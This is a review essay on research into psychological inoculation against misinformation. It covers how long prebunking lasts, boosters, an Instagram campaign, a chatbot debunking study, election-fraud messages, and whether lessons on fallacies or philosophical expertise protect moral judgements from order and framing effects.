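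*Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2021) reports earlier experiments on *Bad News*. In one experiment, the researchers tested players at regular intervals, and the effect lasted at least three months. In a second experiment without the regular tests, the effect was no longer significant after two months.

Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues' *Supplemental Materials* (2020) for that paper give the average ratings. With regular testing, players' reliability ratings of fake news fell by 0.53 points more than the control group's immediately after the game, and the difference was the same at the last test. Without regular testing, the difference shrank from 0.42 to 0.15 points. Players in both experiments took a test straight after the game, so a single test was not enough to preserve the effect for two months. The comparison is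 only suggestive, because the experiments used different people and each followed fewer than 60 players to the end.

*Misinformation Interventions Decay Rapidly Without an Immediate Post-Test* (Capewell, Maertens and colleagues, 2024) compared people who did and did not take an immediate test within the same experiment. Two days after watching a video, those who had taken the test were better than the control group at telling untrustworthy posts from neutral ones (*d* = 0.42), but those who had not were no better (*d* = 0.01). A second experiment found much the same for a game, and the immediate test also strengthened people's memory of the lesson.

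Capewell and colleagues conclude that people must rehearse and apply a lesson for it to last. That may be slightly too strong, since the video experiment had only 503 people across several conditions and could have missed a small effect. The YouTube viewers had no practice either but still did slightly better than the control group up to a day later, although that comparison also had weaknesses. Still, the result is a good reason to discount long-lasting effects reported by studies that tested everyone at the start.

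The testing effect does benefit people who take the test. A campaign could try to reproduce it by adding a short quiz after each video, if enough people were willing to answer.

### Motivation or memory?

Maertens and colleagues used the 2025 experiments to compare three explanations of why protection lasts or fades. In the motivation model, which follows McGuire's account of threat, protection fades as people lose the motivation to defend themselves. In the memory model, protection lasts as long as people remember the lesson. In the combined model, motivation helps people learn the lesson, but how long they stay protected depends mainly on how much they remember.

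The researchers measured memory with 12 questions about the treatment. Eight were yes-or-no questions, such as whether participants had learned about false petitions. The other four were multiple choice. For one, participants had to choose what the messages had been about, and the wrong answers included financial policy and "the political side of bowling". To measure motivation, the researchers asked participants how far they agreed with three statements, for example that thinking about misinformation motivated them to resist it.

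Memory best predicted resistance for the text, the game and the video. Motivation mattered less. In the game experiment, motivation predicted how much people remembered but had no significant direct effect on how they rated misleading posts, which fits the combined model.

These results are mostly correlations. People who pay close attention to a video will remember more of it and may also read posts more carefully, even if remembering the video does not help them do so. In the climate experiment, the memory questions and the main outcome also overlapped, since both depended on recalling the text.

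Research on debunking gives the memory explanation some separate support. Swire-Thompson (2022) describes an experiment in which 612 people rated 16 false and 16 true claims, and some then learned which were which. A month later, belief and memory of the corrections were closely correlated (0.82), and memory explained 66 per cent of the variation in how far people had returned to their old beliefs. The number who had forgotten a correction quadrupled over the month, while the number who remembered but rejected it stayed about the same. However, some people may have guessed what they had been told from what they now believed, which would make the relationship look stronger than it was.

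### What kind of booster works

Boosters are a better test of the memory explanation because researchers can assign them at random. In the fifth experiment, people who had seen the inoculation video watched a second video about nine days later. The second video was either unrelated, the same inoculation video, or one of two new boosters. The threat booster used emotional music and warned about manipulation but did not explain how manipulation works. The memory booster explained the technique again, without the warnings or the music.

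The table shows the results after 29 days. The second column compares each group with people who saw only unrelated videos, and the third compares memory scores with those of people who had no booster.

| Second video | Discernment (*d*) | Gain on the 12-question memory test |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated (no booster) | 0.23 | – |
| Threat booster | 0.26 | 0.20* |
| Same video again | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| Memory booster | 0.44 | 0.54 |

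Only the memory booster clearly improved discernment compared with no booster. Judging by the reported figures, its advantage was about three standard errors, so it was probably not due to chance.

But the results fit the memory explanation less neatly than Maertens and colleagues suggest. Watching the same video again improved memory at least as much as the memory booster did, yet it hardly improved discernment. In another experiment, reading the climate text twice instead of once raised memory scores by 1.35 points, but the gain in protection (*d* = 0.19) was not statistically significant. A five-minute booster version of *Bad News* also improved memory, but people who played it showed no significant protection after 29 days.

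One possible reason is that the memory questions measured the wrong kind of memory. One asked which example the video used to illustrate emotional language, such as changing "serious accident" to "horrific accident" in a headline. A person can remember the headline example and still fail to notice the same trick in a post about something else. The memory booster was also new to its viewers, so they may have paid more attention to it than to a video they had already seen.

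The experiment is weaker evidence about motivation, because the threat booster did not increase it. John Banas, who helped develop the motivation scale, reviewed the paper for the journal and doubted that this booster could have worked. He explains in the published *Peer Review File* that threat is supposed to make people think about a message, so they need some content to think about.

Another reviewer objected to calling 30 days "long-term", and thought the effects after a month were too small for a fair comparison with vaccines. Maertens and colleagues replied that memory researchers call anything longer than a few seconds long-term. They kept the title, but added a warning that psychological inoculation generally protects less well than a vaccine and wears off sooner.

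### How long people keep arguing back

If protection depends on readers arguing against an attack, it should last as long as they can produce counterarguments. Pfau, Compton and colleagues (2006) found in *The conundrum of the timing of counterarguing effects in resistance* that this ability lasted much longer than early inoculation research had suggested. Boosters given 5 to 21 days after the treatment sustained counterarguing for up to 44 days.

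Messages that refuted the same objections as the later attack produced the most counterarguing at first, but the effect declined. Messages that refuted different objections kept people counterarguing for longer. This may be because people who are given ready-made answers repeat them until they forget them, while people who saw different objections refuted have to think of their own answers.

Contrary to McGuire's delay hypothesis, counterarguing did not increase in the days after the treatment. Maertens and colleagues also see no sign that protection grows before it fades. However, McGuire reported the increase after two days, and Maertens and colleagues did not test participants between the day of the treatment and day four.

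Protection may fade even if people can still think of counterarguments. They may find those counterarguments less convincing, or not bother to think of them when they meet an attack in ordinary life.

### Five months on Instagram

Van der Linden and colleagues found the longest-lasting effect in their Instagram study. In February 2025, they showed a 19-second video advertisement to 375,597 UK users aged 18 to 34. The video used the invented headline "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer" as its example of emotional manipulation.

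Between one and ten days later, users took a quiz that asked whether an invented headline used fearmongering, the correct answer, or a false dilemma. Of the 403 answers from people who had watched the video, 59.6 per cent were correct, compared with 38.2 per cent of the 403 answers from a control group, a difference of 21 percentage points.

The researchers repeated the quiz in July, five months after the campaign. This time 66.4 per cent of the video group's 244 answers were right, compared with 44.0 per cent of the control group's 432. The difference, 22 points, had not shrunk. The quiz was anonymous, and the second set of answers probably came mostly from different people.

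Instagram's advertising system does not let researchers assign users to groups at random, so van der Linden and colleagues assigned them by birth month. Users whose profiles listed April, July or October were the control group and did not see the video. Birth month is a reasonable substitute for random assignment because it is unlikely to be related to how well people spot manipulation.

But the researchers gave the quiz only to users who had watched at least half of the video, about 45,000 people or 12 per cent of those it reached. Fewer than 1 per cent of these answered. The control group, about 118,000 users, did not have to watch anything first, as in the YouTube test. Splitting users by birth month had made the two original groups similar, but the quiz then left out everyone in the video group who had watched less than half.

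The main problem is that the 403 people in the video group were about one in every 930 who had been shown the video, and they may have been more careful or better informed than the control group from the start. The small number of answers is less of a problem, because with 403 people in each group, a gap of 21 points is far too large to be chance (the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 15 to 28 points).

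The data contain signs of such a difference. The video group answered the quiz about two and a half times as often per showing as the control group, and clicked a link to learn more about prebunking about three times as often. Van der Linden and colleagues interpret the clicks as an effect of the video. They may be right, but people who were more interested from the start would also have clicked more.

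The effect did not decline over five months, which makes this explanation more plausible. A difference between the kinds of people in the two groups would not fade, but a lesson from a 19-second video should. In the experiments by Maertens and colleagues, a similar video's effect lost significance within two weeks without a booster. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that a message about a single technique is easier to remember, but the video in the Maertens experiments also taught only one technique.

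The researchers could avoid the problem by quizzing people from the whole group assigned to see the video, whether or not they watched it. Van der Linden and colleagues acknowledge that this design is stronger but say it can greatly dilute the effect. If the video helped only the 12 per cent who watched half of it, a gain of 21 points among them would become about 2.6 points overall. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that, the researchers would have needed more than 5,000 answers in each group. A cheaper solution would be to show the control group an unrelated advertisement and quiz only those who watched half of it.

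The quiz also limits what the study can show. Guessing would give 50 per cent right answers. The control group scored below that, and the video group only about ten points above it. The quiz had only one headline, which was manipulative, so the researchers could not measure discernment. Some viewers may have chosen the answer that reminded them of the advertisement.

The study shows that a campaign can reach many people cheaply, at $8.25 for every thousand times the video appeared. It is unclear whether the video taught them anything that lasted five months.

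### Learning from a chatbot

A conversation can also change people's beliefs without teaching them a lasting skill. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) followed 67 people for a month. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, then discussed them with a GPT-4o chatbot. The chatbot searched the web for evidence and tried to persuade them of the right answer. Afterwards, participants judged new items without help.

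Participants were on average 21 per cent more accurate with the chatbot's help. But by the fourth week, their unassisted accuracy after the conversations was 15.3 per cent lower than at the start of the study, mainly because they got worse at judging fake items. Their accuracy before each conversation did not change significantly.

Rani and colleagues suggest that people came to depend on the chatbot, but everyone in the study used it, so tiredness or boredom could also explain the decline. Each person also judged only four new items after each conversation, so the estimates are imprecise. The evidence that people failed to improve is more convincing than the evidence that they got worse.

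The chatbot corrected particular items after people had seen them, which is debunking, not inoculation. Evidence that one photograph of a protest is fake does little to help someone judge a photograph of a court hearing. The chatbot also found the evidence and built the argument itself, whereas the people in Capewell and colleagues' experiments who benefited from an immediate test had to apply the lesson on their own.

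## Does spotting manipulation stop people from being persuaded by it?

McGuire tested whether a belief survived an attack, but most experiments on games and videos test whether people recognise manipulative or unreliable posts. Their results are evidence of protection only if people who recognise manipulation are less persuaded by it. But someone could see that the *Chicago Tribune* headline about the doctor's death was misleading and still feel more nervous about the COVID-19 vaccine.

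Research on repetition suggests that spotting manipulation may not fully stop people from being persuaded by it. According to *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, repeated claims seem truer even when people know that they are false.

### Strengthening a belief or recognising a trick

Fransen and colleagues argue that lessons about manipulation techniques rely on a different process from McGuire's method. McGuire expected his messages to make people think of arguments for the belief under attack, whereas a lesson about a technique is meant to protect people by leading them to reject a message they recognise as manipulative. Fransen and colleagues doubt that this is enough, especially when people scroll through posts without thinking much about the arguments. For subjects such as vaccination and climate change, they recommend going back to inoculation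 on the topic itself.

The distinction is useful, but they claim too much for McGuire's method. They say a strengthened belief can resist all kinds of future attacks, but McGuire found little immediate protection against new objections. Their own replication also did not show that inoculation strengthened beliefs, because inoculated students held their beliefs no more firmly than untreated students did before the attack. If the inoculated students resisted because they remembered the answers to the objections, McGuire's method also depends on recognition, but people recognize a particular argument rather than a technique.

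*An Analysis of Studies Testing Digital Interventions to Inoculate Against Misinformation* (Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on games and videos, which it describes as applying recent extensions of inoculation theory in new ways. Fransen co-wrote the review, so it is not a wholly independent second opinion. *Assessing the Evidence for Digital Interventions to Inoculate against Misinformation* (Media Education Lab, 2025), an announcement of a talk about the review, calls these treatments promising but says it is unclear whether they are effective inoculation. The review therefore examines how strongly the field's theory and experiments support calling them that.

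A game that makes players better at labelling headlines has taught them something, but it hasn't necessarily inoculated them in McGuire's sense. To show inoculation, researchers would have to attack a belief the players hold and find that it holds up better than the same belief in a control group. Cook and colleagues ran this kind of test with the Oregon Petition, but most tests of games and videos don't include an attack on a belief.

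Mixing up outcomes can also distort summaries of the research. Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation*, checked the studies behind the uncorrected version of Lu and colleagues' meta-analysis. They concluded that at least 11 studies did not belong in the analysis of how credible people found misinformation, where they carried 35.7 per cent of the weight. Eight of these had measured something other than credibility.

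### The case for measuring recognition

Prebunking researchers have reasons for measuring recognition. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, which van der Linden and Roozenbeek helped write, defines misinformation by how much evidence of manipulation a claim shows. It uses this definition because the most harmful content is often misleading rather than completely false. On this definition, people who get better at recognising manipulation are better at recognising misinformation, which Biddlestone and colleagues say meta-analyses have shown.

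The consensus statement also presents a model in which exposure to misinformation increases belief in it, and belief increases sharing. If recognising manipulation makes people trust a post less, it could reduce both belief and sharing.

A simple average of the six 2022 video experiments gives a rough *d* of 0.53 for recognising the technique, 0.25 for judging trustworthiness and 0.20 for choosing what to share. The videos therefore did more than teach people to name the technique, but their effect on trust was less than half their effect on recognition. Trusting a post also differs from believing what it says, and the experiments did not measure whether reading the posts changed anyone's opinion about their subjects.

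The evidence from real campaigns is narrower. Maertens and colleagues say in their 2026 overview that governments and other organisations have successfully used inoculation against misinformation on social media. But the YouTube and Instagram studies mainly tested whether people could name a manipulation technique, and the clicks that van der Linden and colleagues recorded on Instagram indicate interest rather than resistance to persuasion.

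### Showing people that they have been fooled

People may also fail to use a lesson because they think it is meant for someone more gullible. Sagarin, Cialdini, Rice and Serna tested this in three experiments on advertisements that appeal to authority (*Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability*, 2002). They taught students to tell a real expert on the product from, for example, an actor dressed as a stockbroker.

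In the first experiment, the lesson made advertisements with illegitimate authorities less persuasive and advertisements with legitimate ones more persuasive, so it did not simply make students more suspicious. In the second, the effect extended to advertisements the students had not seen before, lasted beyond the session and appeared outside the laboratory.

The third experiment tested whether students also needed to see that they were vulnerable. Before the lesson, some students rated an advertisement that used a fake authority. The researchers then pointed out that anyone who had found it even somewhat convincing had been fooled. These students resisted illegitimate authorities most. Simply telling students that they were vulnerable had much less effect.

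This kind of vulnerability differs from McGuire's threat, which concerns the belief. A person can accept that others will attack a belief and still be confident of seeing through the attack. A demonstration makes that confidence harder to keep. It might also work better than the usual warning at the start of a prebunking video, which gives viewers no evidence that they can be manipulated.

The experiments measured how persuasive students found the advertisements, which is a closer measure of persuasion than whether they could name a technique. They don't show whether the students would have bought fewer of the products. The method also depends on people making a mistake first, so a campaign would have to get viewers to commit to a judgement before it explained the trick.

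### Twenty climate tweets in a row

In an experiment across 12 countries, an accuracy-focused inoculation made people slightly better at judging false statements about climate action. The experiment also measured beliefs, feelings and behaviour, so it can help show whether better recognition comes with greater resistance to persuasion.

The researchers divided 6,816 people into eight groups. Six groups read different inoculation texts and then 20 real tweets containing climate disinformation. A seventh group read only the tweets, and the eighth read neither. All the inoculation texts warned that politically motivated groups use misleading tactics. Each then took a different approach:

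- explaining that climate scientists agree
- stressing that those scientists are trustworthy
- discussing the advantages and disadvantages of climate action
- presenting climate action as a moral matter
- asking readers to consider whether information is accurate
- encouraging positive feelings about climate action

Without an inoculation text, the tweets made people feel less positive about climate action (*d* = 0.33) and less sure that climate change is real (*d* = 0.19). Participants could also work through pages of a task that led to real trees being planted, and those who had read the tweets completed about 0.6 fewer pages (*d* = 0.24).

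None of the six texts reliably prevented these effects. The text about positive feelings came closest, offsetting about 30 per cent of the loss in positive feelings about climate action, but the evidence for this was only suggestive. Five of the texts made people more motivated to resist persuasion, but this did not reliably protect them.

People who read the accuracy text became better at distinguishing true statements from false ones (*d* = 0.17) without becoming more suspicious, but there was no sign that the text protected their beliefs or behavior. This fits Fransen and colleagues' argument that recognition and resistance are different. However, the gain in recognition was small, and the experiment could easily have missed a small protective effect on beliefs.

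The researchers looked for effects of at least 0.20 and could rule out benefits that large for feelings and beliefs. But the tweets reduced belief in climate change by only about 0.16 on average across the belief questions, so a text could have prevented much of that drop without its benefit reaching 0.20.

The experiment provides little evidence about McGuire's method, because the texts did not refute the specific arguments in the tweets. It was also a hard test, since participants faced 20 attacks and most inoculation experiments use only one. In an exploratory analysis of feelings after only the first tweet, five of the six inoculated groups were more positive than the group with no inoculation, by 0.10 to 0.17. A short text may help against one attack and then fail as more follow. La Selva, Monacis and van der Linden (2026) still call the approach promising in *Prebunking interventions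 against climate misinformation*, a review of 13 articles.

### Facts about election security

In *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility*, Carey, Fogarty and colleagues (2025) found clearer effects on belief in three experiments on claims of election fraud. Their prebunking messages warned people about false claims and described the measures that keep elections secure. The first two experiments compared these messages with statements by people speaking against their own side's interest, such as Republican officials who rejected Donald Trump's claims of fraud.

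The first experiment took place in the United States before the 2022 midterm elections. The second took place in Brazil in February 2023, after supporters of the defeated president, Jair Bolsonaro, stormed the Congress building. The Brazilian experiment had 2,949 participants, according to the magazine Pesquisa FAPESP. In January 2023, 2,030 of the American participants took part again in the third experiment, which tested the security facts with and without the warning.

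The table shows the percentage of people in each group who gave the answer described. The control groups read unrelated material.

| Experiment and answer | Control | Statements against own side | Facts with warning | Facts without warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US 2022: Biden rightfully won in 2020 | 71.8 | 76.1 | 75.4 | – |
| Brazil: confident in the 2022 election | 56.6 | 64.2 | 63.4 | – |
| Brazil: believed false statements | 29.4 | 27.3 | 23.6 | – |
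| US 2023: confident in the 2022 election | 86.8 | – | 87.1 | 86.8 |
| US 2023: confident in the 2024 election | 84.5 | – | 86.4 | 85.5 |
| US 2023: believed false statements | 19.5 | – | 12.3 | 10.6 |

In Carey's third experiment, the facts reduced belief in false statements by more than a third but hardly changed the share of people who were confident in elections. Among Republicans, belief in them fell from 41.3 per cent to 24.4 per cent when the facts came with the warning, and to 19.7 per cent when they came without it. Linegar and colleagues' messages about election rumours also changed particular beliefs more durably than general confidence. In Carey's experiment, however, about half of the participants had already chosen the highest level of confidence before they read anything, so their answers could not rise.

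Carey and colleagues conclude that the facts, not the warning, made the messages work. On a finer scale than the percentages in the table, the version without a warning significantly improved five of six measures of confidence and beliefs about fraud, while the version with a warning significantly improved none. But the two versions differed significantly from each other on only one of the six. The experiment gives good evidence that people can benefit from the facts without a warning, and much weaker evidence that the warning does harm.

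That is still hard to reconcile with the theory that threat drives inoculation. Carey and colleagues suggest that the warning may have made Republicans sceptical of the message itself, because many regard fact-checkers as biased.

These experiments measured belief but not resistance in McGuire's sense, because participants did not read a new attack after the treatment. The messages may have corrected what people already believed without preparing them for new false claims. Carey and colleagues followed up twice in later months with participants in the first experiment, who could have encountered such claims in ordinary life by then. Some reductions in beliefs about fraud were still detectable, but the increase in belief that Biden had rightfully won was not. Outside experts quoted in Scientific American's *Voting Integrity Messages Fight Misinformation in the Lab* questioned how well the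 messages would work in the real world.

Linegar and colleagues' experiment comes closer to the test missing here because it included an attack after the message. Inoculated people believed the rumour less.

### Sharing and other conduct

The evidence on sharing comes mostly from asking people what they would share. For example, *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation* reported a reduction in sharing based on people's own estimates of how likely they were to share misleading content. People who have just watched a video about manipulation may underestimate how much of this content they will later share. Wang and colleagues tested inoculation in a social media feed and found that it had only limited effectiveness.

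What people share also doesn't reliably show what they believe. According to the American Psychological Association's statement, people sometimes share claims they know are false because they expect social rewards or find the claims interesting or entertaining. Teaching these people to recognise falsehoods gives them little reason to stop. Others may stop sharing a post to protect their reputation, even though they still believe it.

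There is reasonable evidence that lessons about manipulation techniques make people trust manipulative posts somewhat less and make them less willing to share those posts. But there is little direct evidence that the lessons help people's beliefs withstand manipulation or change how people behave. The evidence on belief is stronger for messages that answer particular claims.

Any effect on behaviour would be hard to detect. The consensus statement reports that misinformation has large effects on beliefs, smaller effects on attitudes and small effects on intentions, and that the link between conspiracy beliefs and behaviour is also small, so even a perfect treatment could change average behaviour only a little. In the climate experiment, a text that prevented half of the damage to the tree-planting task would have had an effect of about 0.12. The researchers would have needed about 1,100 people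 in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, but they had about 850.

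## Can moral beliefs be protected against clever but unsound arguments?

Very little research tests this directly. The closest studies are two experiments in which people prepared to defend the value of equality and then read a message attacking it. Other studies have tested whether lessons on fallacies help people find flaws in arguments, and whether professional philosophers make steadier moral judgements than other people.

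### Values as truisms

McGuire chose health truisms because people had never had to defend them. People do argue about morality all the time, but Maio (2002), in *Values*, points out that values such as freedom and equality often serve as premises in these arguments. One person opposes abortion because it threatens the sanctity of life, and another supports it because it promotes freedom, without either having to explain why life or freedom matters.

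Maio and Olson (1998) proposed in *Values as truisms* that values are cultural truisms. Frost (2006) explains in *The Use of Social Values* that a truism in this sense must be something people strongly agree with but have few reasons ready to support.

Maio and Olson tested the second condition by asking people to analyse their reasons for particular values. Someone who already has good reasons for valuing equality should value it about as much afterwards, while someone who finds only weak ones may reconsider. In the first experiment, analysing reasons changed how important people said the values were. In the second, it did so only when the researchers had not supplied supporting reasons beforehand. In the third, the effect appeared across people who differed in a range of personal characteristics.

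Thinking hard about almost anything might shift a rating, but that alone would not explain why reading supporting reasons first prevented the change in the second experiment. However, people who have just read arguments for a value may also be reluctant to change their rating in front of the researchers who supplied those arguments.

Frost reports that Maio and Olson think values get their importance from strong feelings and from memories of acting on them. The way children learn values may contribute, since adults tell them to be honest, not to be a little bit honest. Hauser and colleagues (2007), in *A dissociation between moral judgments and justifications*, similarly found that most people could not give a justification that would account for their own judgements about particular cases.

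A person can be right about equality without being able to say why. Such a person is in the position McGuire described, confident in a belief but unpractised in defending it, which an opponent could exploit. HuffPost's *Creating Attitude Change by Influencing Values* explains that people usually think of counterarguments when they hear an attack on a policy they support, but have less experience of arguing about values. An attack on the value behind the policy may therefore meet less resistance and still change their opinion of the policy.

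### An attack on equality

Bernard, Maio and Olson (2003), in *The vulnerability of values to attack*, tested whether inoculation could protect people's support for equality. In their first experiment, some participants came up with reasons for equality, others came up with refutations of arguments against it, and a third group prepared nothing. A message attacking equality then persuaded both prepared groups less than the unprepared one.

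In McGuire's studies, by contrast, supportive defences gave almost no protection, and students did worse when they had to write a defence than when they read one. Perhaps people have heard more arguments for equality than for brushing their teeth after every meal, so they have something to write. In that case, equality is a truism only in a weaker sense. Or perhaps people who try to list reasons for equality notice how few they have, which gives them the motivation that McGuire thought supportive messages did not provide.

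In the second experiment, some participants wrote refutations, some read reasons for and against equality, and some did both. Writing and reading each added protection, and people who did both resisted the attack most. McGuire's theory can explain this, because reading gives people material and writing gives them practice.

Across both experiments, people who had received a defence argued back more against the attack. Those who argued back more considered equality more important afterwards, and this predicted more favourable attitudes on related issues. The benefit therefore seems to have extended to opinions that depend on the value. But Bernard and colleagues randomly assigned only the defences, as Liu and colleagues did in their experiment on sugary drinks, so this sequence of effects is less certain than the protection itself.

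Reasons for a value may also affect how people behave. *Addressing discrepancies between values and behavior* (Maio, Olson and colleagues, 2001) used a "minimal group" experiment, in which researchers divide people into arbitrary groups and observe how they treat each other. Participants who had thought about their reasons for valuing equality behaved in a more egalitarian way than those who had only been reminded of it.

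These experiments show that people can defend a moral value better after preparation, but not that the preparation helps them tell a bad argument from a good one. Someone who had learned to argue back against every criticism of equality would also have resisted the attack, and would resist sound criticisms too.

### Lessons on fallacies

People who learned to find flaws in arguments might avoid this problem. They could learn to recognize the *slippery slope*, for example, which claims that a first step will lead through a series of others to a bad outcome, although at least one of the later steps need not follow. *Do informal reasoning fallacies really shape decisions?* (Vrbová, Jiřinová and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 383 people. It found strong support for slippery slopes influencing decisions more than non-fallacious reasoning does, but only weak support for appeals to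 fear doing so.

In *Learning about informal fallacies and the detection of fake news*, Hruschka and Appel (2023) taught German undergraduates to recognise five fallacies, including the slippery slope, in a half-hour online lesson. The lesson included an analysed example of each fallacy and two or three questions to ask about an argument. A comparison group took a lesson of similar length about fake news.

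The paper illustrates the slippery slope with a speech in which Donald Trump attacked Ford for planning a factory in Mexico. He said illegal immigrants would drive the cars over the border and probably end up stealing them. A listener should ask what evidence there is that building the factory would lead to the thefts.

About a week later, the 116 students in the final sample read 12 fallacious arguments, decided whether each was fallacious and explained what was wrong with it. The fallacy group did much better (*d* = 1.07). None of the five videos tested in 2022 had as large an effect on recognising a technique.

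Some of this advantage may come from the design. The second session began with four quiz questions about the lesson, with feedback, which refreshed students' memory just before the test. The test included only three sound arguments, and these did not count towards the score, so a bias towards calling arguments fallacious could have raised students' scores for spotting fallacies, though not for explaining them.

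The students also judged six real and six fake news stories. The fallacy group did no better than the comparison group, scoring 0.16 against 0.18 on a scale from 0 (no ability to tell them apart) to 1 (perfect discernment). Students who were better at identifying fallacies were also better at judging news (a correlation of 0.37), but this could be because more careful students do better at both. Hruschka and Appel had no untreated group, so the two lessons could have helped equally or not at all.

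The fallacy lesson did not make students more suspicious than the fake news lesson did, since the fallacy group rated the news stories as slightly more accurate overall. But the experiment did not test whether students who can recognize a slippery slope argument are harder to talk out of a moral belief.

### Do philosophers do better?

Half an hour of training may be too little to have much effect. Professional philosophers have spent years analysing arguments, and many specialise in ethics. Cushman and Greene (2011) suggest that philosophers might start with ordinary moral intuitions but be unusually good at working out which to keep.

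Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested this with several kinds of moral case, including the trolley problem. In the Switch case, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. In the Push case, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a heavy man in front of the boxcar. Many people accept diverting the boxcar but not pushing the man.

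People who judge Push first tend to condemn it and then judge Switch more harshly than they otherwise would, even though the order of the cases should not affect their judgments. In a sample that included about 280 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, order affected the philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's.

The order also seemed to influence which principles the philosophers accepted. The *doctrine of double effect* holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good result than as a foreseen side effect, which would explain why pushing is worse than diverting. In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, Schwitzgebel (2012) reports that 62 per cent of philosophers who read Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46 per cent of those who read Push first. He concludes that in such cases philosophers are more skilled at finding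 principles to justify their judgements afterwards than at applying principles consistently.

Jeremy Pierce, commenting on Schwitzgebel's post, objected that working from cases to principles may be the right way to do ethics. Schwitzgebel replied that philosophers would not accept the order of two questions as a reason to endorse a principle. That seems right, but the result did not replicate well. When Schwitzgebel and Cushman repeated the test in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), 59 per cent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after reading Switch first and 62 per cent after reading it second.

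The order effect on the cases themselves did replicate. The 2015 experiment included 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Some read a Drop case instead of Push. In Drop, the bystander pulls a lever to drop a person into the boxcar's path. The table shows the percentage who gave the same moral rating to both cases they read.

| Group and cases | Switch first | Switch second |
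|---|---|---|
| Everyone, Push and Switch | 24 | 45 |
| Everyone, Drop and Switch | 46 | 70 |
| Philosophy professors specialising in ethics, either pair | 26 | 56 |
| All other philosophers, either pair | 42 | 52 |

The shift looks larger among ethics specialists than among other philosophers, but the difference could be due to chance. The experiment had enough participants to detect a fairly small difference between philosophers and non-philosophers, but found no statistically significant one.

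Wording also affected philosophers' judgements. In one scenario, participants chose between saving 200 of 800 people for certain and taking a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. When a scenario described the options in terms of how many people would be saved, 32 per cent of philosophers took the gamble. When it described equivalent options in terms of how many would die, 79 per cent did. The figures for other academics were 43 and 83 per cent.

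Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others, but order and wording influenced them just as much. Philosophers who said they were experts on these problems, or that they already had stable opinions, did no better, and neither did those who already knew about framing effects and so had, in a sense, already been inoculated.

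David Mandel has argued that the answers may be reasonable, because people could take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have mattered equally whether a scenario came first or second, but it mattered less when the scenario came second.

Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested five kinds of framing on moral philosophers and laypeople, and found a significant overall effect on both groups. They argue that philosophers have an advantage in some cases, because whether the same act was described as saving five swimmers or killing a fisherman significantly influenced only laypeople's judgments. This is weak evidence, because an effect can be significant in one group and not the other without the groups differing reliably. The researchers also acknowledged in the comments that correcting for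 the number of tests would make even the laypeople's result non-significant.

These experiments suggest that expertise does little to protect quick judgements about cases from the effects of order and wording. Many moral arguments start from such judgements, and whoever writes the argument chooses the order and the wording. But the experiments don't show that philosophers fall for bad arguments, because changing the order or wording of cases is not an argument. Philosophers at work also spend much longer on a case than the minute or so that participants took, and Schwitzgebel mentions that a preliminary look at published papers on the trolley problem found no strong relationship between the order of the cases and the author's conclusions.

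### A chain of small steps

The trolley cases can also form an argument that leads by plausible steps to a repugnant conclusion:

1. It is right to divert the boxcar, because one death is better than five.
2. If so, it is right to drop a person in front of it, because the bystander still pulls a lever and one person still dies instead of five.
3. If so, it is right to push the person, because it cannot matter whether the bystander uses a lever or their hands.
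4. If so, a surgeon may kill a healthy visitor and use the organs to save five patients, because once again one person dies and five live.

Ratings from the 2015 experiment show how the middle steps can seem small. On a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral and higher numbers are morally worse, Switch averaged 3.7, Drop 4.5 and Push 5.3. A reader might overlook a difference of 0.8 points, but two such differences separate a slightly good act from a clearly bad one. The order of the argument also helps the person making it, since people rated Drop at 4.3 if they had already read Switch and 4.8 if they had not.

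An inoculation message modelled on McGuire's text about check-ups would first state that the surgeon must not kill the visitor, then warn that clever arguments can lead people by small steps to the opposite conclusion. It would then briefly present one of those steps, such as the claim that dropping a person is no worse than diverting the boxcar because one person dies either way.

The refutation could be that the death plays a different part in the two cases. Diverting the boxcar would save the five even if the side track were empty, but dropping a person saves them only because the body stops the boxcar. The surgeon likewise needs the visitor's body. Readers could then ask whether the plan in any new case would still work without the victim.

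This refutation relies on the doctrine of double effect, which about four in ten philosophers in the 2015 experiment did not endorse. An opponent could also attack it with a case in which the side track loops back towards the five, so that diverting the boxcar saves them only because it hits the one person. Michael Otsuka, commenting on Schwitzgebel's post, notes that moral philosophers widely think it permissible to divert the boxcar in various cases of this kind. If they are right, readers who rely on their new question will reach the wrong answer in such cases. But Otsuka suspects that this intuition depends on which cases philosophers saw first.

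People who agree that the surgeon would be wrong can also disagree about where the argument fails. Some would reject the second step because it uses a person as a means. Others would accept every step before the hospital case and reject that one because patients must be able to trust their doctors. Still others would refuse even to divert the boxcar. Someone who judges actions only by their results might accept the conclusion. Any refutation the message uses will therefore fail to convince some readers.

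Calling the argument a slippery slope does not solve this problem. Trump made a prediction in his argument about Ford, so a listener could ask for evidence. The surgeon argument contains no prediction and depends on each case being like the last in every way that matters. Whether the cases are alike in this way is the moral question in dispute. Svedholm-Häkkinen and Kiikeri (2022), in *Cognitive miserliness in argument literacy?*, describe fallacies as arguments whose reasons are irrelevant or insufficient. In the surgeon argument, the number of lives saved is clearly relevant, but people disagree about whether it is sufficient.

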